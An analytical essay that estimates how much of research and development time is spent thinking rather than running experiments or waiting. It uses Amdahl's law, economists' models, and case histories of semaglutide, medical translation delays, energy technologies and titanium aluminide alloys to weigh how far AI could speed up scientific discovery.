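# How much of scientific discovery time was waiting rather than thinking, and what that implies for AI

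## How research time is divided, and what speeding up one part can achieve

Research and development turns scientific findings into things people can use, such as medicines, battery materials and industrial enzymes. It often takes ten years or more. Researchers spend part of that time reasoning about the problem and part running experiments, many of which cannot start until an earlier one has finished. They also wait for permits, money, deliveries and patients, and no one works on some ideas for years after they are first proposed.

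How research time is divided matters for forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) because AI speeds up some of these activities far more than others. DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, notes that an AI model answers within seconds, but the measurements supporting its answer can take weeks. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, expects advanced AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, compare that forecast with the view of the economist Daron Acemoglu, who excludes changes to the scientific process from his ten-year estimates because he thinks large ones are unlikely in that time. How close progress can come to Amodei's forecast depends heavily on how much research time used to be spent thinking.

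### One drug's calendar

The diabetes drug semaglutide (brand name Ozempic) imitates GLP-1, a gut hormone that stimulates insulin release, and stays in the blood long enough to be injected once a week. It finished phase 2, the mid-sized trials that look for an effect and a suitable dose, in 2010. Novo Nordisk (2012), its Danish developer, delayed phase 3, the large final trials, because it first wanted to compare semaglutide with a weekly version of its older drug liraglutide. That version was still in phase 1, the small early trials of safety. The company had earlier said that it expected to present its plans for both drugs in the second half of 2011. It decided to take semaglutide into phase 3 on 21 June 2012 and planned to start the first trial in the first half of 2013.

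The planned start of phase 3 was therefore between two and three and a half years after the end of phase 2. For semaglutide this was mostly waiting, though the company was running trials of liraglutide in the meantime and used their results to decide. Faster analysis of the semaglutide data would not have produced the liraglutide results sooner, but better prediction might have shortened the wait, because a team that could tell in advance which drug had the better weekly profile would not have needed the comparison.

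The phase 3 programme enrolled more than 8,000 adults. Novo Nordisk applied for approval on 5 December 2016 (Novo Nordisk, 2016), and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved semaglutide exactly a year later (Novo Nordisk, *Ozempic® (semaglutide) approved in the US*, 2017).

### Four kinds of time

Elapsed time is the calendar time from a stated start to a stated end. Thinking time is the part of it when a project advances only as fast as people reason, read, design, analyse or write. Experiment time is when an experiment or trial is being prepared or run, including while cells grow, reactions proceed and patients are followed up. Waiting time is when the project is held up by an approval, recruitment, a delivery, funding, a queue or a pending decision. Unpursued time is the time before any project exists, when the idea is within reach but nobody is working on it.

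Clinical trials combine waiting and experiment. The months spent enrolling patients count as waiting, and the months spent following them after enrolment ends count as experiment. A trial that takes 18 months to enrol its patients and then follows the last of them for 12 has 18 months of waiting and 12 of experiment, even though doctors were already observing the first patients during enrolment.

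Regulatory review also counts as waiting, because the project team can do little to hurry it. But the reviewers spend much of that time reading and analysing, so waiting and thinking overlap. An AI system that sped up the reviewers' thinking would shorten the team's wait.

Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* lists delays in biomedical research that can be sorted using this scheme. A successful grant application takes 12 to 18 months from submission to award. Ethics committees must approve work on people and animals, universities negotiate over the transfer of materials and data, and shared instruments have waiting lists. All of this is waiting time. Breeding a mouse colony to the right genotype also takes many months, but this counts as experiment time because it is biological growth. Blekhman's figures are a practitioner's estimates rather than a measured breakdown.

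The choice of starting point can matter more than any of these borderline cases. A medicine may take ten years from the first project meeting but twenty-five from the finding that made it possible. If thinking takes up two of those years, it fills a fifth of the shorter period but less than a tenth of the longer one, most of which is the fifteen years before anyone pursued the finding. A share of research time therefore means little unless we know when the period starts and ends and how the time within it is classified.

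### Hours, calendars and the critical path

Timesheets are a poor guide to why research takes as long as it does. A biologist may read and write for thirty hours in a week while a cell culture grows. Her timesheet will show almost nothing but thinking, even though the start of the next step depends only on how fast the culture grows.

Engineers call the chain of dependent steps that sets a project's earliest possible finish the critical path. Suppose a trial can't start until its protocol is written, which takes two months, and a batch of the drug is made, which takes six, and both jobs begin on the same day. An AI system that wrote the protocol in a minute would save no time, because the drug would still take six months. Speeding up manufacture instead would bring the trial forward by a month for each month saved, until manufacture also took two months and the protocol began to limit the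 start date.

Speed can mean either latency, which is how long one experiment takes, or throughput, which is how many experiments a laboratory completes per week. A laboratory that runs 96 three-week tests side by side completes 32 a week on average, but each result still takes three weeks. Robots and extra equipment often raise throughput without reducing latency. Whether that shortens a project depends on how many of its tests require results from earlier ones.

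Reports on AI use in research organisations mostly measure throughput or effort. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of AI agents for every human workday, and its experimenters were each running a record number of experiments. DeBardeleben, who relays these figures, adds that more computing power may explain part of the rise in experiments and that throughput does not translate directly into scientific progress. The figures also do not measure how much sooner any project finished.

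### From molecule to medicine

Many of the best-documented timelines come from drug development. Researchers first choose a target in the body and look for a molecule that acts on it. They then test the molecule in cells and animals. Phase 1 trials test the drug's safety and how it behaves in the body in small groups of people, phase 2 trials test whether it has an effect and at what dose, and phase 3 trials measure benefit and harm in hundreds or thousands of patients. Finally, the company applies to regulators, who review the application. Companies call the gap between one phase and the next "white space". The share of candidates that fail at a stage is that stage's "attrition".

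Some of these steps take a set amount of time that better thinking cannot shorten. *Semaglutide from Bench to Bedside* (Weiskirchen and Lonardo, 2025) follows semaglutide through the whole sequence. The animal work included 26 weeks of repeated dosing in rats and 52 weeks in monkeys, to find out what long exposure does. Better software can plan such a study and analyse it overnight, but the monkeys still have to receive the drug for a year. If shorter studies are enough to let human trials begin, running the long study alongside the trials may keep its 52 weeks from adding to the total development time, though the study itself takes just as long.

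Chemists search for the molecule in rounds called design-make-test cycles. They propose a compound, make it, test it and use the result to propose the next. *The Discovery and Development of Liraglutide and Semaglutide* (Knudsen and Lau, 2019) describes these rounds at Novo Nordisk, where Knudsen and Lau both worked. The natural hormone GLP-1 disappears from the blood within minutes, so the chemists wanted to attach a fatty acid that would bind it to albumin, a long-lived blood protein, and make it last longer. To find out where the fatty acid could go, they first replaced the hormone's building blocks one at a time with alanine, a simple amino acid, and saw which positions were essential for the hormone to work.

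Next they attached fatty acids of various lengths at various places and measured how strongly each compound activated the human GLP-1 receptor in hamster kidney cells. Their published table has 36 entries, including the unmodified hormone, which reached half its maximum effect at a concentration of 55 picomolar (a lower number means a stronger compound). Attaching a 16-carbon fatty acid at position 8, near the sensitive end of the molecule, raised that concentration to 1,260 picomolar. With the same fatty acid at position 26 it was 61, almost as potent as the original, and that design became liraglutide. For semaglutide, the team varied the link between the hormone and the fatty acid, then the fatty acid itself, and settled on an 18-carbon type with an acid group at each end.

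The chemists could make and test many variants at once within a round, but they could not sensibly choose attachment points until they had the results of the alanine swaps. This serial dependence, where one step needs the result of an earlier one, is why a research project with plenty of staff and equipment can still take years.

### Amdahl's law

The usual estimate of how much a project can gain when only one part of it gets faster comes from Gene Amdahl's 1967 argument about computer processors.

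Call the old duration of a project 1. Let a fraction f of it become S times faster. That part now takes f/S. The rest, 1 − f, takes as long as before, so the new duration is (1 − f) + f/S. The acceleration factor is the old duration divided by the new one:

acceleration = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/S)

As S grows, f/S shrinks towards zero and the acceleration approaches 1/(1 − f). The part that nobody has sped up fixes this ceiling.

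If thinking takes a fifth of a project's time, making it ten times faster speeds up the project by a factor of 1.22, and making it infinitely fast raises that to 1.25. An AI that thinks a million times faster than a person would therefore finish the project only slightly sooner than one that thinks ten times faster. Doubling the pace of a project requires speeding up a part that takes at least half of the total time, and a tenfold gain requires one that takes at least nine tenths.

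Blekhman applies the law to a much smaller share of the timeline. If reading the literature and forming hypotheses take up 5% of a project's timeline, doing both a hundred times faster shortens the project by slightly less than 5%. The arithmetic is right, but the 5% is an assumption, and it leaves out design, analysis and writing, which also count as thinking and would raise the figure.

### A ten-year project

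A hypothetical project takes ten years from its first day to a finished product, with two years spent on thinking, five on experiments and three on waiting. The experiments run one after another, in 20 rounds of three months each.

| What changes | Thinking | Experiments | Waiting | Total | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 years | 5 years | 3 years | 10 years | 1 |
| Thinking becomes instant | 0 | 5 years | 3 years | 8 years | 1.25 |
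| Rounds also fall from 20 to 5 | 0 | 1.25 years | 3 years | 4.25 years | about 2.4 |
| Waiting also halves | 0 | 1.25 years | 1.5 years | 2.75 years | about 3.6 |

Better cognition can speed up this project in three ways, which people often conflate when they argue about AI and science. It can make the same thinking faster, which saves two years if the thinking becomes instant. It can choose experiments so well that fewer are needed. Fifteen fewer rounds save three years and nine months, nearly twice as much, even though each remaining round takes just as long. Or it can shorten the waits, for instance by drafting an application in a day, or by immediately doing an analysis that would otherwise have meant a three-week wait for a specialist.

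Only the first of these is a plain case of Amdahl's law with thinking as the accelerated part. Someone who puts the thinking share at 20% and concludes that AI can speed up the project by at most a quarter is assuming that the number of rounds stays fixed, while someone who promises a far larger gain is assuming that it falls. Whether better thinking can remove three rounds out of four is disputed. The example assumes it can only to show how much the speedup depends on the number of rounds.

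A saving looks larger the later it is counted. Halving the waits saves a year and a half, the smallest of the three savings, but it raises the acceleration from 2.4 to 3.6 because little else remains by then. Applied to the original ten-year project, the same saving would have sped it up by a factor of less than 1.2.

The example also assumes that waiting time doesn't depend on the number of rounds, which is rarely quite true. Suppose one of the three waiting years is spent waiting for deliveries, spread evenly over the 20 rounds. Cutting the rounds to five then also removes nine months of that waiting, and the total in the third row falls from 4.25 years to 3.5.

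Blekhman describes a large reduction in waiting at a start-up called Capable, which announced a laboratory that gets from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of its six modules, drug design, is AI in the ordinary sense, and another is the computing infrastructure behind it. To reach 24 hours, the company built its own animal facility, got its protocols approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. Blekhman concludes that the speed came from reorganising the laboratory. That seems right for the waiting, though getting results this quickly is also more useful to a company that can produce the next design overnight.

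### Parallel work, failures and shifting shares

Amdahl's law describes a single job of fixed size that gets finished. Research differs from this in ways that can raise or lower the gain from speeding up one part.

One way to shorten research is to run tests in parallel. Imagine a material with five yes-or-no design choices and a test that takes three months. A team that settles the choices one at a time needs five rounds, or 15 months. A team that makes and tests all 32 combinations at once needs only three months, even though its thinking is no better and each test takes just as long. This doesn't work when there are too many combinations to test at once, or when nobody knows what the choices are until the first results come in.

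*The Novelty Bottleneck*, a 2026 paper on human effort in AI-assisted work, compares Amdahl's law with two others from computing. Gustafson's law describes how much more work extra capacity can do in a fixed time. A laboratory with instant analysis, for example, might keep its three-month rounds but examine ten times as many samples in each. Under Brooks's law, each person added to a late project increases the communication among its members, and this overhead grows with the square of their number. In the paper's own model, AI agents take over routine subtasks, and human thought about whatever is new is the part that is hard to speed up. The usual picture of laboratory science uses the same formula, but with thought as the part that speeds up and experiments as the part that holds it back.

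Timelines of successful products also leave out failed projects, so they cannot show the benefit of choosing projects better. Suppose one project in ten succeeds, each takes ten years, and a laboratory runs them one after another. It will need a hundred years on average for one success. If better judgement in choosing projects doubles the success rate, the average falls to fifty years, even though each project still takes ten. Real companies run projects side by side, so they would see the gain as more successes per year. A larger supply of ideas does not guarantee this gain. DeBardeleben warns that every project in a programme can look plausible on its own while all of them rest on the same mistaken assumption, and recommends keeping some laboratory capacity for experiments that could expose it.

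The shares also change. Waiting takes up 30% of the invented project at the start, 37.5% once thinking is instant, and 71% once the rounds have fallen to five. An organisation at that last stage has far more reason than before to tackle its approvals and queues, as Capable did. A breakdown of past research time describes how people worked when thinking was slow, so it may be a poor guide to a process that they rebuild around fast thinking.

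One could also argue that AI will remove whatever becomes the next obstacle. DeBardeleben takes this objection seriously, because choosing questions and checking conclusions both involve reasoning and should get faster too. On this account, the remaining delays come from things reasoning cannot supply, such as a measurement nobody has made or a decision for which some institution must be accountable. Some delay of this kind surely exists, but how many years it adds is an empirical question, and the answer differs from field to field.

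### Guesses for different fields

Duraisamy, a turbulence researcher, tries to quantify those differences in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*. The paper sorts the obstacles to progress into five groups: deep intelligence, routine labour, experiments and data, infrastructure and capital, and proving that something works, which includes regulation and peer review. AI mainly affects the first two.

In pure mathematics, perhaps 90% of the obstacle lies in those two groups, so AI could raise the pace of research to at most ten times the present one. In commercial aviation, AI might address 30%, which limits the pace to about 1.4 times the present one. The rest is prototypes, thousands of hours of physical tests, certification, factories and the replacement of whole fleets. Duraisamy gives no percentage for drugs and materials, but expects years between a promising design and results in humans, however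 quickly the design appears.

Duraisamy presents these shares as illustrative guesses. They describe "the bottleneck" loosely and are not based on any record of elapsed time. Money, for example, is one of the five groups, but a shortage of money delays a project only while it stops work. Duraisamy concedes that the groups overlap and that the shares may change once AI crosses some threshold, in which case the gain could be larger than the formula allows.

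Results in mathematics have since provided a test of the higher guess. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with 372 families of results, after posing about 4,000 open problems to an internal model. An average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. DeBardeleben reads the release as a sign that the limiting work is moving to formal checking, review, correction and the absorption of results by other mathematicians. The possible speedup again depends on what counts as the end of the task. If the task ends with a computer-checked proof, almost all of it runs inside a machine and a ceiling of ten looks too low. But if mathematicians must also understand the result and build on it, the time they spend reading still counts.

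### Economists' models of research with bottlenecks

Economists have built the same concern into models of how research produces knowledge. Agrawal and colleagues divide scientific work into four stages: finding a question, forming an idea, designing something specific to test, and testing it. Their running example is the search for a small molecule that binds to a faulty protein. The idea marks out a space of molecules, the design stage picks candidates from it, and the test measures whether they bind. The output of new ideas depends on the number of scientists, on the stock of existing ideas and on the scientists' productivity, and productivity is the product of four numbers, one per stage:

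productivity = α (questions) × β (ideas) × γ (designs) × δ (testing)

They think AI has helped most with design so far, and their main example is AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein shapes. They warn that later experiments and clinical trials may keep overall gains small for a long time.

Their formula does not produce that result by itself. It multiplies four numbers, so a tenfold increase in any one of them raises the product tenfold, even if the others stay the same. A weak testing stage keeps output low, but it does not cap the gains from better design. Those gains are capped only if the stages add together, as durations do, so that the slow ones come to dominate the total.

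Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, uses a model in which the way research tasks combine can be adjusted. Suppose two tasks have equal weight and an output of 1 each, and one of them then improves without limit. Overall progress also grows without limit if it is the geometric mean of the two outputs, but it never exceeds 2 if it is the harmonic mean, which is Amdahl's law in another notation. Jones regards the harmonic mean as a reasonable middle case because his earlier study with Ahmadpoor, covering hundreds of scientific and technological fields, found a value close to it for the median field. That study looked at differences among the people on research teams, so applying its result to machines requires a further inference. As further support, Jones notes that computers do in a minute regression calculations that would take a lifetime by hand, yet economics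 has not advanced at anything like that rate.

Jones calculates how much infinitely capable AI could speed up research, using the harmonic mean to combine tasks and assuming that a third of research spending goes to equipment, materials and other non-labour inputs. If AI becomes infinitely productive at every task machines already perform, progress becomes 2.25 times as fast. If AI can perform only half of those tasks, because the others need microscopes or particle accelerators, progress becomes 1.44 times as fast. Automating a quarter of the research tasks people do now, with infinite productivity at everything machines then do, raises the limit to 4 times, and automating 90% raises it to 225 times. The share of tasks AI can perform therefore matters far more than how well it performs any of them. Jones expects very large gains in fields that are almost entirely cognitive, such as pure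 mathematics and software, and possibly modest ones in drug development and particle physics.

These limits are higher than the simple form of Amdahl's law would give. Removing a third of the work from a fixed job speeds it up 1.5 times, but Jones's limit is 2.25, which is 1.5 times 1.5. The second factor arises because the laboratory in his model moves the money it used to spend on the perfected tasks to the remaining ones. His results are rates of progress per dollar, and spending more on a task often won't shorten it. A company that saves on analysis can open more trial sites and enrol its patients sooner, but it cannot pay to shorten a 52-week animal study. Where such studies lie on the critical path, the gain in calendar time will fall short of Jones's limits.

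## Histories: the decades between a first finding and a product

Researchers have mostly measured how long discovery takes by starting with a medicine or material already in use, finding the earliest work it depended on, and counting the years between. The gap is usually two decades or more. Most of these histories consist of dates, with little about what people were doing between them.

### The 17-year figure

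The best-known estimate, often cited by writers on medical research, is that evidence takes 17 years on average to reach clinical practice. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Slote Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers that quantified delays in medical research. Three sources had arrived at 17 years while measuring different things.

Balas and Boren estimated the time from original research to use in practice by adding up studies that each covered part of the path, because they had no direct measurement of the whole. One of those studies found that its part took 6 to 13 years, so the total is 17 to 23 years. Grant and colleagues traced five advances in the care of newborn babies back through four generations of cited papers. The papers spanned 13 years for artificial surfactant (which keeps premature lungs open), 21 years for intravenous feeding and 17 years for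 the other three. Wratschko put the time from a drug's discovery to market at 12 years on average and 17 at most.

The number is therefore a sum in one source, a typical value in another and a maximum in the third. Slote Morris and colleagues suspect that the estimates agree partly because of limits in the records. Citation indexes, archives and memories are all less complete for older events, so long delays are hard to measure and estimates may cluster below some upper limit.

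The delays also vary widely around the average. Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues, one of the teams in the review, measured the time from first description to first specific use for highly cited medical interventions, and the middle half of their cases ran from 0 to 221 years. Sometimes practice even came before the evidence, as when doctors widely gave lidocaine to heart attack patients as a preventive for 25 years without evidence that it worked. Clot-dissolving drugs, by contrast, became a standard recommendation six years after a review of the evidence supported them.

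Most of the 23 papers used publications as their markers because publications have dates. A year spent waiting for a grant or an ethics committee doesn't produce a dated publication. Slote Morris and colleagues distinguish delays due to necessary work from waits that add nothing, but the papers they reviewed rarely did.

The length of the delay matters to anyone deciding how much research to fund. An earlier British study by Wooding, Grant and others estimated that heart disease research returned 9% a year from better health alone, assuming a delay of 17 years. The estimate rose to 13% with a 10-year delay and fell to 6% with a 25-year delay. In 2020 Hanney, Grant and others used the 17-year figure as a benchmark for speed when they asked why a COVID-19 vaccine might take only 17 months.

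### Seven histories on overlapping tracks

In *How long does biomedical research take?*, Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues (2015) followed seven treatments and health policies into use in the United Kingdom to find where the delays occurred. They divided each history into tracks, such as discovery research, human trials, reviews of the evidence and national policy. Because tracks can overlap, they counted the time on each only until work on the next began.

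Their history of screening for abdominal aortic aneurysms, dangerous bulges in the body's main artery, shows the effect of this rule. A study of one community began in 1984 and reported in 1991, but a large randomised trial had already started in 1989, so the community study counts for five years instead of seven. Counting this way comes closer to the critical path than adding up the full length of every study.

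The table gives five of the histories in years. Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a talking treatment, did not go through numbered trial phases, so the years before its first evidence review run from the start of human research.

| Case in Hanney and colleagues | Discovery to human research | Then to phase 3 | Then to first evidence review | Then to first policy statement | Then to national roll-out | Total |
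|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amlodipine (blood pressure drug) | 3 | 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 23 |
| Olanzapine (antipsychotic drug) | 4 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 20 |
| Aneurysm screening | 0 | 6 | 14 | 5 | 1 | 26 |
| CBT for depression | 15 | – | 12 | 12 | 10 | 49 |
| CBT for schizophrenia | 17 | – | 23 | 0 | 8 | 48 |

Amlodipine reached phase 3 six years after its discovery, and the other 17 years came later. Patients did not spend all of those later years waiting. Olanzapine, for example, was already on sale when Britain's guideline body, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), recommended it in 2002, and NICE had only recently begun to publish clinical guidelines. Part of the apparent delay in turning research into treatment is therefore the time before a suitable institution existed.

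The choice of start and end points matters as much here as it did for the 17-year figure. "Discovery" in these histories means the moment when someone defined an intervention and chose it for testing. Olanzapine's 20 years become 28 if the count includes the earlier research. Britain banned tobacco advertising on television 26 years after the first evidence that smoking causes disease, and banned it widely 54 years after that evidence.

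Hanney and colleagues noticed more avoidable delay within the discovery track than in the moves between tracks, such as from laboratory to clinic or from clinic to policy. They saw this in the histories of amlodipine and of both uses of CBT. They present it as a tentative observation, because they had only seven cases and their discovery track lumps together many kinds of work.

They also suggest that some of the delay came from queues. Promising treatments compete for research capacity and regulators' attention. When a treatment was waiting, nobody could be sure that it deserved to go ahead of the rest, though a historian who knows that it worked may see the wait as a mistake. Moving it forward would also have delayed something else, unless the queue became shorter.

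Two of the histories show what shortened such waits. When a large trial of amlodipine stopped early because more patients were dying in the comparison group, its researchers saved time by analysing and publishing the results quickly, and NICE saved time by revising its guideline ahead of other work. For CBT, the government paid to train more therapists because there were too few, a shortage that better analysis would have done little to relieve.

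### Dating a field by its publications

Histories of single treatments depend on someone's judgement about which paper came first. McNamee, Walsh and Ledley (2017), in *Timelines of translational science*, replaced that judgement with a formula. They took the 138 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2010 to 2014, leaving out diagnostics and new versions of old drugs, and identified the biological target of each, usually the protein it acts on. For drugs that copy a natural protein, they used the protein itself. They then counted the papers published each year on each target in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research.

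The total typically starts slowly, grows roughly exponentially for a period and then levels off. They fitted this curve to it:

log N = log L / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

N is the number of papers published by year t, L is the number at which the curve levels off, r sets how quickly it rises, and t₀ is the midpoint of the growth period. A target's "initiation" is the year in which growth in log N accelerates most, and its "established" point is the year in which that growth slows most. Both follow directly from the fitted curve:

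initiation = t₀ − 1.317/r

established = t₀ + 1.317/r

If the literature on a target levels off at 10,000 papers, initiation comes at about the 7th paper by these formulas, and the established point at about the 1,430th. About six in seven of the papers are still to come at the established point.

The curve fitted the targets of 102 drugs. Another 19 had targets whose publications grew in some other way, and 17 had no clearly identified target. For the 102, the median initiation year was 1974. The median time from initiation was 25 years to the established point, 29 years to the first clinical trial and 36 years to approval. The trials and review together had a median of only 8 years. (Medians of different intervals need not add up exactly.)

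The formula often puts initiation well before the discovery that people remember. The cystic fibrosis drug ivacaftor acts on the protein CFTR, which researchers identified in the 1980s. The formula dates initiation to 1976, when geneticists were making early attempts to trace the disease through families. For 40 drugs, McNamee and colleagues compared their fitted dates with those in an earlier study by Eder and colleagues, who had picked the first important publication by hand. The fitted dates were 12 years earlier on average. Eder's median time from first publication to approval, for a different but overlapping set of drugs, was 22 years. Much of the difference between 22 and 36 years therefore comes from the choice of starting point.

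Nearly half of the 102 drugs were followers, which act on a target that an earlier drug had already reached. The median initiation year was 1968 for followers' targets and 1978 for the targets of drugs that were the first of their kind. A follower's time to approval is longer than the time the field took to produce its first medicine, so including followers probably raises the overall median time to approval.

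### What filled the 25 years

For every target, the model's two dates are 2.63/r years apart, where r is the rate at which the literature grew. A gap of 25 years therefore shows only that r was about 0.105. Two fields could have identical curves even if one spent the period running slow animal experiments and the other was short of money.

Some of the time was probably spent waiting for tools. Half of the targets had reached initiation by 1974, when gene cloning was a year or so old and nobody had a quick way to read DNA. Chemists could not screen molecules against a protein that nobody had yet isolated. This delay does not fit neatly into any of the four kinds of time. The years cannot be counted as unpursued, because the drug was not yet within reach, and often there was no drug project to be kept waiting. Developing the missing tool was itself a research project elsewhere, with its own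 thinking, experiments and waits, and no drug that needed the tool could be developed until that project succeeded.

McNamee and colleagues offer a more hopeful reading. They suggest that publication grows quickly while new questions keep appearing and slows once researchers have answered many of them, so the established point may mark when a field's biology stops being "too complex" to design drugs around. If so, speeding up basic research could save more time than speeding up trials, because the period before the first trial is three to four times as long as the trials.

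Two findings seem to support this. None of the drugs won approval before its target was established, and the roughly 70% that entered trials after that point spent an average of 8.5 years in development, compared with 11.5 for the others. But the difference in development time could arise even if maturity had no effect, because sorting drugs by when their trials began tends to put the slow ones in the early group. Suppose two drugs win approval ten years after their targets become established, one after 8 years of trials and the other after 12. The faster drug entered trials two years after its target was established, and the slower one two years before.

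The first finding is harder to dismiss, but it doesn't show that maturity causes success either. Drug companies' interest in a promising target may itself lead to more papers about it. McNamee and colleagues caution against drawing causal conclusions and call for studies of failed drugs, which their sample excludes.

The 36 years are compatible with almost any estimate of the speedup from faster thinking. If all 29 years before the first trial were thinking time, instant thinking would make the whole path about five times as fast. If only a tenth of those years were thinking time, it would make the path about 9% faster. We cannot determine from the growth curve which case is closer to the truth.

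### From invention to market in energy and materials

Long gaps are common outside medicine too. In *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018) studied 13 technologies, including power stations, batteries, televisions and the car. They measured the time from the first laboratory prototype, through the first commercial sale (or, for power stations, the first commercial supply to the grid), to the point when the technology reached 20% of its highest level of use. The median was 32 years, ranging from 20 for flat-screen televisions to 69 for the car.

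Only the period before the first sale, which had a median of 18 years, is mainly research and development. How fast a product then spreads depends on other things, such as growth in the market. Cars took 46 years to go from the first Ford Model T to the 20% mark, mainly because the American car market kept growing for most of the century as the population and incomes rose. The 20% rule also makes the youngest technologies look fast, because their use has not yet peaked.

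In one of the 13 cases, an efficient type of gas turbine, part of the wait has a known cause. European rules restricted the use of natural gas for generating electricity from 1975 to 1990. Britain got its first commercial power station using this turbine in 1990, and the technology passed the 20% mark within five years. Regulation therefore held the turbine back for 15 of its 46 years, and neither an inventor nor an AI could have shortened that delay by thinking harder about turbines.

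Gross and colleagues date the invention of the lithium-ion battery to 1979, its first sale to 1991 and its widespread use to 2006. The US government used the same battery as its example when it launched the Materials Genome Initiative, a programme to develop new materials in half the time. The National Science and Technology Council's *Materials Genome Initiative for Global Competitiveness* (2011) puts the usual time for a new class of materials at 10 to 20 years "from initial research to first use". It gives 20 years for the battery, but that runs past first use, from a laboratory concept in the mid-1970s to wide adoption in the late 1990s. The time to the first sale in 1991 would be about 15 years.

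The origin of the 10-to-20-year range is unclear. The National Science and Technology Council quotes a 2008 US National Academies report, *A Vision for Integrated Computational Materials Engineering*, which gave the same range and proposed using computer modelling to cut it to two or three years "in the best scenarios". The report's sentence cites no data, and the Council's version omits "in the best scenarios". The White House later wrote on its *Materials Genome Initiative* web page that moving a material from discovery to store shelves "can take 20 years".

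Five years into the programme, the US standards agency NIST noted in *Quantitative Benchmark for Time to Market (QBTM) for New Materials Innovation* (2016) that nobody had a consistent method for measuring how long materials take to reach the market, which made it hard to tell whether the programme was halving that time. The range may still be about right, since it fits the battery and includes the median of 18 years before first sale in Gross and colleagues. But it is a rule of thumb that doesn't break the time down.

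The National Science and Technology Council attributes the delay to repeated trial and error and to a development process in which separate teams handle seven successive stages and seldom pass information back. On this account, better prediction would save time mainly by removing experiments, which is also the idea behind today's robotic materials laboratories. A detailed history of one material gives some support to both explanations and identifies several other kinds of delay.

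### Titanium aluminides, stage by stage

Titanium aluminides, alloys of titanium and aluminium, weigh about half as much as the nickel alloys in jet engines and work at temperatures nearly as high, so they could make engines much lighter. The National Academies' *Materials Development and Commercialization Process*, written in the late 1990s, traces their development from 1956, when the engine maker General Electric began paying for studies at the Armour Research Foundation. Early results were promising, but General Electric cut the funding and the work stopped.

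Other groups took up the alloys in the 1960s. A team at the research organisation Battelle tried to forge them with standard hammer equipment, and the alloys shattered. Word spread, and engine designers came to think of them as hopelessly brittle. A few researchers carried on with basic studies, but nobody resumed practical development until 1972.

It resumed partly by accident. Harry Lipsitt and his colleagues at the Air Force Materials Laboratory were looking for materials that combined the properties of metals and ceramics, and an alloy that shattered like a ceramic seemed a good candidate. Within two years they had a version that was far easier to shape, which brought in money for several engine makers. But much of the work concerned defence systems, and secrecy kept the results from circulating.

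The Air Force team was also shaping and baking parts from powder, a method that industry could not use. At a conference in 1975, a vice president of a titanium company told the researchers that the industry was not equipped for powder methods and that they should cast the molten alloy in moulds. They switched to casting, which set them back considerably, and took until the late 1980s to develop alloys that they could make into various engine parts.

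General Electric later ran such parts through 1,500 cycles of heating and cooling without trouble. More than 40 years after the first studies, engine designers still had not adopted the material. For planes that would carry 300 people, they preferred alloys with long service records, and the material still had a reputation for brittleness. Lipsitt began carrying intricately shaped parts in his briefcase to prove that people could make them.

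| Period | What happened | Kind of time |
|---|---|---|
| From 1956 | First studies, until General Electric withdrew its money | Experiment, then waiting |
| 1960s to 1972 | Failed forging, then almost no practical work | Brief experiment, then mostly unpursued |
| 1972 to 1974 | Development of a more workable alloy | Experiment |
| 1974 to 1975 | Parts made from powder | Experiment, on a route industry could not use |
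| 1975 to late 1980s | Development of alloys for casting | Experiment |
| Late 1980s to late 1990s | Engine tests, and designers' reluctance to adopt | Some experiment, mostly waiting |

This classification is approximate because the National Academies give few exact dates, but experiments clearly took the most time, at least about 15 years. Waiting took roughly a decade, as did time when the work was not pursued. No period was spent mainly on thinking. These durations alone suggest that faster reasoning could have saved very little time.

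The story suggests that better reasoning could have saved years. The Air Force team chose powder without knowing what titanium producers could do. People in the industry knew, and one conversation in 1972 might have prevented the detour. People believed the alloys were hopeless because of a test with ordinary forging equipment, and a more careful reading of that failure might have shortened the gap before 1972. In both cases the gain would have come from choosing better work, not from doing the same analysis faster. An AI could have warned the team about casting only if someone had written the relevant facts down where it could find them.

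Better judgement would have done less to shorten the final stretch, because designers wanted a record of safe service, which a part can acquire only by flying. A model that reliably predicted how the alloy would age might have reduced the evidence they needed, but they would first have had to trust the model.

Materials that met less resistance were sometimes slow to arrive too. The engine maker Pratt & Whitney had single-crystal turbine blades by the end of the 1960s, but they did not reach the commercial market until 1982. Experiments and engineering took up most of the time in between. The failure of some related blades in a military test led to five years of intensive research, and the company needed better furnaces and process controls to bring down the cost.

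A project that is expected to take a long time can be delayed further because it struggles to raise money. The National Academies' *Setting the Scene* notes that a 20-year development time is beyond the planning horizon of most businesses, and that new materials seldom attract venture capital. If AI shortened the early research enough to bring a material within investors' horizons, it could also remove some of the wait for funding.

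### The projects without an end date

Gross and colleagues deliberately left out failed technologies, and every drug in McNamee and colleagues' sample won approval. Any list of successful materials from the late 1990s would have left out titanium aluminides, which had then been in development for four decades.

Leaving out unfinished projects can make discovery look faster than it is. Suppose half of all new ideas take 15 years to become products and half take 45, and the number of new ideas per year doubles every 15 years. This year's fast products come from ideas people had 15 years ago. The slow ones come from ideas people had 45 years ago, when there were a quarter as many new ideas per year as there were 15 years ago. A study of this year's products would find four fast ones for every slow one, even though half of the new ideas each year were slow.

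Selection can also exaggerate the delay, because people tend to collect striking examples of it. Neodymium magnets, now common in electric motors, went from discovery in 1984 to commercial production in 1986. Manufacturers already wanted a replacement for magnets made with cobalt, which had become hard to obtain. Such cases seldom appear in arguments about how slow materials research is.

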